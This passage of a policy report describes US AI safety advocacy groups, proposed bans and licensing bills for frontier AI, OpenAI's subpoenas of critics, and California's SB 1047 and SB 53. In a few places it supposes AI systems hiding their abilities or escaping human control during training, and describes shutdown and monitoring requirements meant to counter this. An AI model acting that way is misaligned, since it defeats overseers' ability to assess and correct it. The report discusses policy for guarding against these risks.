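| ARI's emergency power | ARI | A government order, which lapses unless a court sees evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
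| Statement on superintelligence (2025) | Future of Life Institute | A ban until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar | A permanent ban |

ARI's plan and a ban on superintelligence differ in who bears the burden of proof. ARI would let a developer that meets the standards continue unless the government can show danger, while a ban would stop anyone from building superintelligence until its safety is established, or permanently. People who expect clear warning signs before a disaster have good reason to prefer ARI's approach, because it gives up fewer of the technology's benefits. Those who think an advanced system could hide its abilities, or improve too quickly for a court to keep up, will want to stop development before there is any evidence of harm.

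Sanders and Casar, who propose banning superintelligence, defined it as systems that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That threshold is lower than the usual one because it includes AI that only equals people, and it could cover systems that companies already hope to sell. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill would bring comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

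House Speaker Mike Johnson has ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying it would make the United States lose its lead over China. ARI can defend its plan against that objection more easily, because the plan lets development continue and ARI presents clear rules as a help to American companies. But those who favor a ban also have conservative support. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping people in charge of AI, as do the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and Sanders called for restrictions on AI at a Washington event in September, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

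### How bipartisan is ARI?

ARI has worked with elected officials from both parties since its first year. Its first forum at the Capitol, in May 2024, drew the Republican senators Todd Young and Joni Ernst and the Democratic representatives Ted Lieu, Jim Himes and Don Beyer. Himes argued for a data privacy law first, while Ernst warned against rules that would hinder future opportunities (Gastfriend, 2024, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum*).

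ARI organized a letter from state legislators opposing a federal override of state AI laws in the 2025 defense bill. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent signed it. The Republican signers were opposing their own party's leaders, which takes commitment. Republicans made up 37 percent of the signers but held more than half of the country's state legislative seats, so the coalition still leans Democratic despite substantial Republican support.

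The letter is also a favorable test, because many Republicans defend states' rights on any subject. The party's leaders are harder to win over to new federal rules on AI companies. In September 2026 Johnson said AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called on Congress to act immediately. ARI responded to Trump with a poll in which, by its account, voters in both parties rejected the word "hoax". It also keeps looking for language that conservatives can accept. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other organizations from the left and right wrote to Trump, asking him to publish his administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Their letter opened by thanking him for his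 work on AI.

Carson's political plans may make it harder for the group to present itself as bipartisan. Two people familiar with those plans told Politico in November 2026 that he was likely to run for president (McHugh, *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*). Republican offices may be less willing to work with a group whose president is seeking the Democratic nomination. Carson can point out that Public First, the election network he cofounded with a former Republican congressman, spent millions on Republican candidates that year.

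ARI's allies on the left have mostly been partners in the preemption fight, but critics on the right say the movement serves Anthropic. Crozier (2026) wrote in the conservative Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies back organizations warning about AI. ARI is linked to Anthropic through Carson. ARI takes no corporate money, but he also cofounded Public First Action, which had received $40 million from Anthropic by November, according to McHugh, plus $1 million from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

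Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* that it operates "fully independently of our donors". In October 2026 it publicly criticized the safety standards, system of checks and treatment of state laws in Anthropic's draft for a federal law. That is better evidence of independence than ARI's own assurance, since a front for Anthropic would be unlikely to attack the company's main legislative proposal. Still, ARI and Anthropic both want federal oversight of frontier AI, and Carson has a reason to stay on good terms with such a large donor.

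People on the left often complain that the wider AI safety movement's talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. ARI is less open to this criticism than groups that work only on catastrophe, because it also lobbies on discrimination, children's safety and data centers. But its staff is small, and time spent on issues such as data center contracts leaves less for frontier models.

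## How did Encode change from a youth movement into a professional lobby?

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, when she was 15, as Encode Justice, a network of student volunteers opposed to biased algorithms. At first she feared that officials would rely on AI that worked badly, but after ChatGPT appeared she worried more about AI that was too powerful. She also replaced the large volunteer network with a small paid staff, which now relies on other organizations for much of its political influence. In 2025 that staff came into open conflict with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

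### A campaign against a bail algorithm

Revanur's first cause was a California law to abolish cash bail, the money that defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial. The bail bond industry forced a referendum on the law, Proposition 25, in November 2020. The law would have required judges to use a "risk-assessment tool", an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested or skip the trial. A defendant with a high score would have gone to jail with no option to pay. Judges could overrule the tool, but experts told Vice that judges who did so usually locked people up (*California bill would mandate crime prediction algorithms instead of cash bail*).

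Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* reports that Revanur, then a high school student in San Jose, volunteered to help defeat Proposition 25 after reading about racial bias in criminal justice software. She noticed how few young people had a voice in the campaign, according to *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* in The Williams Record, the student newspaper of the college she first attended. After voters rejected the measure, the group moved on to other technologies, such as facial recognition. On her website, Revanur described the group's work as political advocacy, community organizing, teaching and producing content.

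The volunteers were high school and college students. The Williams Record put their number at 600, in 40 countries. Encode could ask them to turn out in a particular state or to get other people to call their member of Congress. But volunteers outside the United States had no member of Congress to call, so the network could do less in Washington than its size suggests.

### From weak AI to powerful AI

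Revanur told 80,000 Hours that in 2020 she expected society to give AI more and more authority. She worried that people would overestimate biased or unreliable systems and defer to them for efficiency. Friends tried, with little success, to persuade her that much more capable AI was the bigger problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college, and using such systems every day convinced her that she had badly underestimated how far the technology would go.

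The group's demands changed more slowly. In 2023 Revanur led youth organizations in a letter asking Congress and the White House to put young people on AI advisory boards. The encyclopedia entry *Sneha Revanur* traces the letter to her concern about generative AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, but the request was for youth representation.

Encode's founder never had to give up her original concern to take on catastrophic risk, because both are about people handing authority to machines. Encode still works on children's chatbots and sexual deepfakes alongside catastrophic risk, and it has funders from both areas. Its published list includes the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and America's Promise Alliance, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finance work on catastrophic risk.

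Revanur uses her mistake to warn other advocates. Politics rewards persuasive people, and she thinks they can master a message without ever asking whether they believe it.

### Why Encode gave up mass volunteering

Revanur gives two reasons for dropping the volunteer model. The first is that building and motivating a network of unpaid students took a lot of work, and even when the students turned out, she found it hard to convert their activity into "genuine political outcomes". She gives no figures for calls made or votes changed, so it's difficult to check her comparison with paid lobbying.

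Her second reason was that people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed. She said she didn't want to call herself the voice of the people or exaggerate support that might not exist. A parents' group or an actors' union has settled views on its own issue and can speak for itself.

Revanur's interviewer suggested that a mass movement might suit the present better because so many people are now angry about AI. Revanur's point about representation doesn't fully answer this, since Encode could help voters call their legislators without claiming to speak for them. The resources needed for organizing are a stronger reason for the change. Encode still uses some pressure from voters, and it joined ARI's petition drive in Massachusetts in 2026.

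Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, joined in 2024. In October 2025, just after California enacted SB 53, Encode still had only three full-time employees, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Revanur wasn't one of them, because she was still in college. The team had grown to ten by July 2026, so Encode did most of its hiring after SB 53, its best-known success. One of the new jobs took over the volunteers' role. Jesse Rothman, a policy advisor who previously ran a task force on AI in criminal justice, manages coalitions for AI safety bills, according to Encode.

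### How the coalition works

Encode first looks for groups that already have a grievance against AI companies. Few of its partners came to politics because of catastrophic risk. They include mothers whose children died after using AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners), Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who want to stop others from cloning their voices, and conservative family organizations that see AI as a threat to the human spirit.

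It then asks them to make their own case. A mother tells a legislator about her child, and Encode doesn't write her lines or present itself as her representative. Revanur takes this approach partly on principle, but she also says it works better. A legislator can more easily dismiss a policy analyst's forecast than a parent's account of something that has already happened.

Adam Billen, one of Encode's two executive directors, keeps the partners in touch through monthly coordination calls, which Revanur says involve hundreds of allies. Between calls, a partner who dislikes a line in a bill can phone Encode and ask why it's there. Revanur says partners who have worked with Encode through several fights tend to give it the benefit of the doubt, quibble less and often come around to its position.

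Finally, Encode sets limits on what it will support and tells partners when a proposal crosses them. Calvin's review of child-safety bills for free-speech problems is the clearest example. Refusing can strain a partnership, but a group that endorses every proposal from its partners will eventually have to defend a bad law.

Nearly all of this account comes from Encode's own president, who counts coalition building among the main measures of the group's impact. Public letters can confirm who signed, but not whether a partner would have signed without Encode's involvement.

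### Do coalitions settle for too little?

An alliance this broad may ask only for what every member can accept. A parents' group has little reason to lobby for audits of frontier models, and a conservative group may oppose the regulator who would read them. Encode could then win many signatures for a demand that would do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

Revanur calls this a fair concern but says that Encode's limits keep it from drifting into bills it shouldn't support, and that trust lets it persuade partners to accept provisions they wouldn't have chosen. She adds that the problem is smaller when the aim is only to stop a bill, as in the fight against federal preemption.

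Strict limits, her first answer, can keep Encode from signing something bad, but they can't make its partners ask for something stronger. Trust is a better answer, though it hasn't yet been tested in the hardest case, a bill that gives only some partners what they want. Parents would have good reason to accept if Congress offered them a strong child-safety law in exchange for weak rules on frontier models.

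Encode's caution also reflects Revanur's own views. She favors requiring all AI companies to adopt practices that a few already follow voluntarily, and she thinks advocates can do harm by demanding too much too soon. Encode's early demands would therefore be modest even if it had no coalition partners. She expects to ask for more as the risks grow, but if AI improves as fast as she fears, there may not be time for many rounds of demands.

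### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later planned a restructuring that would give its for-profit business more freedom. Elon Musk, who had helped launch the lab, sued to stop the plan, and OpenAI filed counterclaims against him in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Encode filed an amicus brief in the case, which lets an outsider advise the court without becoming a party. Calvin argued that OpenAI had chosen the nonprofit form to protect its commitment to the public, and that "the public interest requires they keep their word", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

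Encode also helped lead Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. It now lists the outcome among its wins, saying it worked to preserve nonprofit control and get more money to the OpenAI Foundation, and links as support to an announcement that Delaware's attorney general had completed her review. The announcement is weak evidence that Encode changed the terms, because the attorney general had legal authority over the restructuring and had filed her own amicus brief, and other nonprofits were pressing for similar protections.

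### The subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI's lawyers issued two subpoenas (legal demands for documents), one to Encode and one to Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. SB 53 was then in its final negotiations, and Calvin didn't make the subpoenas public until October 10, after the governor had signed the bill. He told Goldman that he hadn't wanted a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits.

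Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the list of nine requests, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post hostile to the company, reproduces in full. Most concerned Musk, including any part he had in founding or funding Encode. Two also covered contact with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute. But three went well beyond possible ties to rivals:

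- the name of every Encode funder, with the date and amount of each gift;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any possible change to it;
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

Kwon said Encode had invited questions by supporting Musk, who he said was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial gain. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest" against the company. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and denied that it had anything to do with SB 53, which he said OpenAI hadn't opposed. He said the word "all" was standard language that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, as saying the company's main goal was "transparency in terms of who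 funded these organizations".

Calvin called the Musk case a pretext for intimidating critics. He wrote that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He conceded that a subpoena to Encode alone about its funders and any contact with Musk might have been in good faith, but he objected to the demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53.

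Kwon has a point about disclosure, because Encode's public list of funders names foundations but not individual donors. Michael Page, a litigator who once worked at OpenAI, replied that the amicus brief included funding information and that companies have no general right to know who pays their critics. Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups, so he wasn't neutral. He accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence relevant to its claims against Musk if it kept its requests narrow.

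The court had noticed how broadly OpenAI was seeking evidence. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a judge said in August that the court was reconsidering its decision to allow part of the company's search, given how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". At least seven nonprofits had reported subpoenas by October. Page said none of the three others he named had filed a brief in the case, though all had criticized the restructuring. This undercuts Kwon's explanation that Encode had drawn the subpoena by joining the lawsuit. Kwon said in a later post that the other groups had also backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised the same questions about their funding.

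None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way, but thought that OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Either way, the subpoenas burdened the nonprofits, although Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Revanur recalled fears that OpenAI would obtain the staff's texts or that their conversations with legislators would leak. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose only employee, Tyler Johnston, told Field that insurers then refused to cover him.

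Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the lawyers' exchanges had been civil, and that Encode had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He also said the period for gathering evidence had closed.

### The reaction and the easing of relations

Calvin's posts drew six million views, by Revanur's count, and some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Many people in AI heard of Encode for the first time, and Revanur took the attention as a sign that powerful people had begun to take the group seriously.

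In a measured public statement, Revanur said that OpenAI's tactics fell well below the standards it should meet, but also that its concern about collusion was reasonable and that it wanted to be a force for good. Her interviewer thought this read like appeasement, but Revanur answered that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. As a youth movement, Encode could have kept up the attack, but a lobby that negotiates amendments needs its opponents to be willing to talk to it.

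By May 2026 Revanur said relations with OpenAI had improved "quite a bit". The company had backed an Illinois bill with third-party audits, a requirement it had opposed during the debate on SB 53. She credited outside pressure, employees who had started paying attention to the company's politics, and OpenAI's realization that fighting all regulation wasn't working. She didn't claim that Encode's restraint had caused the change, and she still described some of the company's political activities as "pretty shady".

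## Why did the Center for AI Policy's licensing bill fail?

The Center for AI Policy drafted a federal licensing bill for advanced AI in 2024 and a narrower one in 2025, but no member of Congress appears to have introduced either. Unlike Encode, the group asked for most of what it wanted at the outset. It ran short of money within weeks of publishing the second bill, so that bill had little chance to win support. The first bill's strictness can't fully explain its failure, because the same Congress also failed to pass far milder AI proposals.

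### The 2024 bill

The Center for AI Policy posted its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in March 2024 and announced it on April 9. In the group's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, argued that AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with catastrophic risk on their own.

In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi went through the bill section by section and quoted much of it. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems into four tiers.

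| Tier | Systems covered | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | 10^24 operations or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High concern | Any system with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Get permits for hardware, training, model weights and release |
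| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The bill set an initial threshold of 10^24 operations, which the agency could change. The state laws later used a threshold 100 times higher, 10^26 operations, and even Zvi, who supports licensing, thought the bill's threshold was too low.

A panel of three randomly chosen officials would have scored each permit application within 60 days. The panel would have considered the developer's reputation as well as its safety plans, and the bill set no passing score. A developer could have appealed to a board and then to the courts. Senior officials at the agency could not have owned AI stocks or worked for a leading AI company in the previous three years.

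The bill also provided for tracking high-performance AI chips. In an emergency, the president could have suspended permits, seized model weights or halted all AI development for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend the powers. Green-Lowe wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval, which implies that the agency could have used them before getting that approval.

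### One model's path through the tiers

A company some way behind the leaders might plan to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 times the bill's lower threshold, so the model would start in the medium tier. The company would have to register who will train it, where, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and then test it each month.

In the fourth month the model scores 82 percent on one of the bill's listed benchmarks. The limit is 80 percent, so the company has to stop training and report the result. The model is now a high-concern system and needs four permits.

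The hardware permit covers only the chips the company has described, and the company must apply again to add substantially more. To get the training permit, it must predict what the model will be able to do and explain why that is safe. It must also plan how to halt if the prediction proves wrong and protect against the model escaping during training. Another permit lets it keep the finished weights. To release the model, it must offer evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably does what its developers intend) and show how it would monitor the model and shut it down.

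The company could perhaps apply for the first three permits together, but it couldn't apply for the release permit until it had a final version of the model. That makes at least two rounds of up to 60 days each, if the panels meet their deadlines. If the company first releases the model to hospitals and later wants to sell it to the public, it may have to apply again, because the permit covers a specific set of users. Publishing the weights would be even harder. The bill prohibited automatic rejection of open models, but by Zvi's count, such a model would fail five of the eight considerations for release.

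If a customer then connected the model to badly written software and the combination caused a disaster, strict liability would mean that victims didn't have to prove the developer was careless. Under joint and several liability, they could recover full damages from the developer even if the customer shared the blame. Knowingly defying an emergency order would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

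Zvi noticed that the criminal penalties would have given a reckless developer a reason not to apply for a permit. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit was a felony, but using or improving one without ever applying was only a misdemeanor.

The bill would have classified any system near the frontier as high-concern from the start, so a leading company's next model would never have been in the medium tier. Developers of specialized tools for tasks such as weather forecasting or fraud detection could have used a form less than two pages long.

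### What critics found in the text

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning it would require people to get government permission before they act. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which also opposes heavy regulation of technology, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career.

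Chilson could point to specific clauses. New federal rules normally wait 60 days for congressional review, but the agency could have skipped the wait by citing a major security risk. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could have reissued it after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. Courts would have needed clear and convincing evidence to weaken a rule that tightened the standards. Zvi defended most of the bill but called the 20 percent clause "shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

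Zvi himself worried most about how much the bill left to the agency's judgment. A developer could spend heavily on a model without knowing what the permit would require, and officials could favor companies they liked. He could see why the drafters had done this, since developers would find ways around any fixed technical rule.

Other readers thought the bill would miss some of the danger. Jules Robins pointed out that developers might learn to train frontier models on scattered computers, which would make it harder to find them by tracking chips. A commenter on *RTFB* said the drafters had written as if only America could build advanced AI. Zvi showed the bill to someone who works on unrelated political causes. That person thought it was professionally drafted but considered creating a new agency a serious mistake and would have used an existing one.

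### What changed in 2025

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released its second bill, the Responsible AI Act, on April 29, 2025, three months into President Trump's second term. Green-Lowe described it as a "more Republican-friendly" version that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, which was the biggest change from the first bill.

| Subject | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
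| Scope | Duties begin at 10^24 operations | Exempts developers that spend under $1 billion on training, and narrow systems |
| Who checks a model | Panels of officials, with private experts to help them | Independent auditors, whose work a federal office reviews |
| Power to block release | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Tracking of high-performance chips | Security and customer checks at the largest data centers; reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 AI chips in a quarter |
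| Private lawsuits | Allowed under strict liability | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

The spending threshold was ten times the one in ARI's 2026 plan. This addressed the complaint that the first bill covered models that were too small, but it excluded any dangerous model that a developer could train for less than the threshold.

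The group kept in its bill the federal power to block a model's release because it thought audits would be weak without that power. Green-Lowe wrote that companies often gave outside evaluators an early version of a model and too little time, and that an evaluator who objected had no leverage. If failing an audit could stop a launch, companies would have to cooperate.

The Center for AI Policy acknowledged on its *Model Legislation* page that the 2025 bill was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress that year, but also described it as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. The group offered to help any office that wanted to write a compromise or use only part of the bill, and didn't mind if its own name was removed.

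### Hundreds of meetings and no sponsor

The 2024 bill had no sponsor when it came out. In a fundraising appeal a year later, Green-Lowe addressed the objection that an effective group would have found one by then. He answered that Congress moves on its own schedule, and he did not name a sponsor for either bill.

Senators did introduce related bills. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office. The Center for AI Policy applauded the proposal, though Green-Lowe objected that it dealt only with weapons of mass destruction and ignored the possibility of AI escaping human control. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came closer to licensing because it would have had the Energy Department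 approve models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the two senators had published their own one-page AI framework in September 2023, before the Center had a bill to share.

The group tried hard to find a sponsor but failed. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, most of whom soon left, and reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. By Green-Lowe's count, it had held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events by May 2025, and had published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks to congressional staff.

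Green-Lowe also said that three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to other bills. He wouldn't name the offices because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check his claim. None of those bills passed. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defense and spending bills, and the group sent fifteen. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million helping companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers.

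### Why the money ran out

By May 2025 the group had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe published an appeal warning that the group would close without new money within 30 days. In 2024 some donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half, and eight funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, turned it down or ignored it.

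Green-Lowe blamed the funders' priorities. He announced a series of posts arguing that people who worry about AI safety should spend more on advocacy and less on research, and that institutional problems had led the movement to underfund advocacy. Some refusals fit his theory, since some funders had told him that politics no longer looked like an effective way to make AI safer. Other funders had found better uses for their money, or had heard from third parties that the Center for AI Policy wasn't worth funding. He said none of them gave him a specific criticism of the Center's work.

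One commenter on the appeal drew the opposite conclusion from the same refusals, arguing that when every major funder passes on a well-known group, there is usually a reason, and funders seldom want to state it publicly. The commenter also doubted that politics had scared them all off, because some private donors can tolerate political risk. But the commenter claimed no inside knowledge, and the same argument would count against any group in trouble, deservedly or not.

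The group's tactics had drawn criticism since 2024. One reader of its launch announcement thought that publicizing a bill with no supporters in Congress made the whole cause look bad and could backfire, but granted that it was honest. But a donor who called the group perhaps the best use of an extra dollar gave it $10,000, and a former collaborator praised its skill and nonpartisan reputation.

Its legal form, a 501(c)(4), also made fundraising harder. Many donors keep their donations in accounts that can pay only charities, and the charities that funded 501(c)(4) groups had limited budgets for it. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40 percent of the group's work would have qualified for charitable money. He was setting up a sister charity to receive it, but the IRS hadn't yet approved the application.

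ARI's finances count against both of the broader explanations. ARI has the same legal form as the Center for AI Policy and still raised millions, mainly from an affiliate of Open Philanthropy as far as is known. Some large donors were therefore willing to fund advocacy but declined to fund the Center. The likelier cause is the Center's reputation or its demands, although no public evidence shows which mattered more.

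The Center for AI Policy later announced that it had run out of funding and stopped most of its work. It continued to run a network for young advocates and a free service reviewing draft bills, and it kept its legal status in case a donor wanted to revive the organization.

### A strong text or a passable one?

Green-Lowe expected Congress to do little about AI for years and then to act all at once after a disaster, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks. He believed a group with a finished bill and allies in key congressional offices would be ready for that moment. He thought advocates had wasted one such chance in the spring of 2023, when warnings from AI scientists and executives alarmed Congress but nobody had a bill to offer.

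Something like that moment came in 2026, after the group had closed. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model of the same class. LawAI, a legal research group, said this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and called the result "a de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described it similarly. ARI (2026) reported that by August the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it hadn't specified.

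Green-Lowe was right that licensing could go from the fringe to government practice within months. He had also warned that a government without emergency powers written in advance might overreact, and an abrupt order based on export law fits that warning well. But he wanted a statute because a president's orders are easy to reverse, and officials used their existing powers instead of asking Congress for the ones in his bill. The group wasn't there to lobby for the bill, so his plan never got a full test.

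He also hoped that a complete bill would give legislators something to measure other proposals against. Later federal proposals resemble parts of the 2025 text. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026, requires annual independent audits, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But that idea may not have come from the Center for AI Policy, which was already commenting on Senator John Hickenlooper's ideas about outside audits in June 2024, when its own bill still relied on panels of officials. The group had most wanted to keep a federal agency's veto over releases, but the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 gave no agency that power, according to *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

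ARI has also come to favor a power to stop dangerous releases, as in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The arrival of much more capable models by then is a simpler explanation for the change than a bill from a group that had closed.

Judging by its 406 meetings, the Center for AI Policy seems to have kept its access to congressional offices despite its ambitious bill. Offices still invited its proposals even though it was sometimes rude in public, calling one Senate plan a "roadmap to nowhere" and accusing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of an "unquenchable craving for power". Green-Lowe agreed with those who prefer modest bills that a group can lose access by asking for too much, but they disagreed about how much was too much. He wouldn't ask for a ban on superintelligence because the subject drew blank stares from congressional staff and quickly ended meetings, whereas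 mandatory audits got him invited back.

There's little sign that the bill discredited milder ones. Six months after it came out, ARI still found more than 60 signers for its October letter on the AI Safety Institute. Congress didn't act on the letter or pass the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. In July 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) also made smaller requests, on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. If the licensing bill had been the problem, at least some of these milder measures should have done better.

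State bills are a better test, because some became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, finds that the most demanding approaches failed, while those close to what companies already did were enacted. Of the three enacted laws, only Illinois's kept mandatory outside audits, and none requires a license. OpenAI had publicly favored licensing in 2023, so the idea was more respectable when the Center for AI Policy was founded than when it sought a sponsor for its bill.

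That is strong evidence that modest bills are a good way to get a law passed soon. It doesn't rebut Green-Lowe's other argument, that modest laws wouldn't be enough. In 2026 ARI wrote that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years.

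## What did the groups win and lose in California?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have made developers of frontier models take precautions against catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 mostly makes them disclose the precautions they choose to take. The safety groups lost mandatory audits, a shutdown requirement and much larger penalties. In return they got a law on frontier AI in the state where several of the leading developers are based. In September 2026 California added a voluntary system for auditing AI, which another organization had sponsored.

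### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its outside sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, a group that works mainly on economic policy. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes the duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and put safeguards in place. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor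 would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope and set audit standards. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat.

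Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a planned state agency, leaving only the smaller board. He also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state, limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done harm, and changed the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed the final version by a ratio of about three to one.

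The bill faced serious opposition despite those margins. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models, and Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Many startups and researchers feared that developers would stop publishing model weights if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations said the bill wrongly treated size as a measure of danger, because a small specialized model might be riskier than a large general one.

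### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom borrowed the trade associations' argument. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to basic functions. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading.

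He rejected two other arguments against the bill, writing that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's first two objections also apply to SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and takes little account of how customers use a model. So the veto message explains only part of why he rejected one bill and signed the other. SB 53 imposed much lighter requirements on companies, and it came with an expert report that he had commissioned.

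### The working group and the second bill

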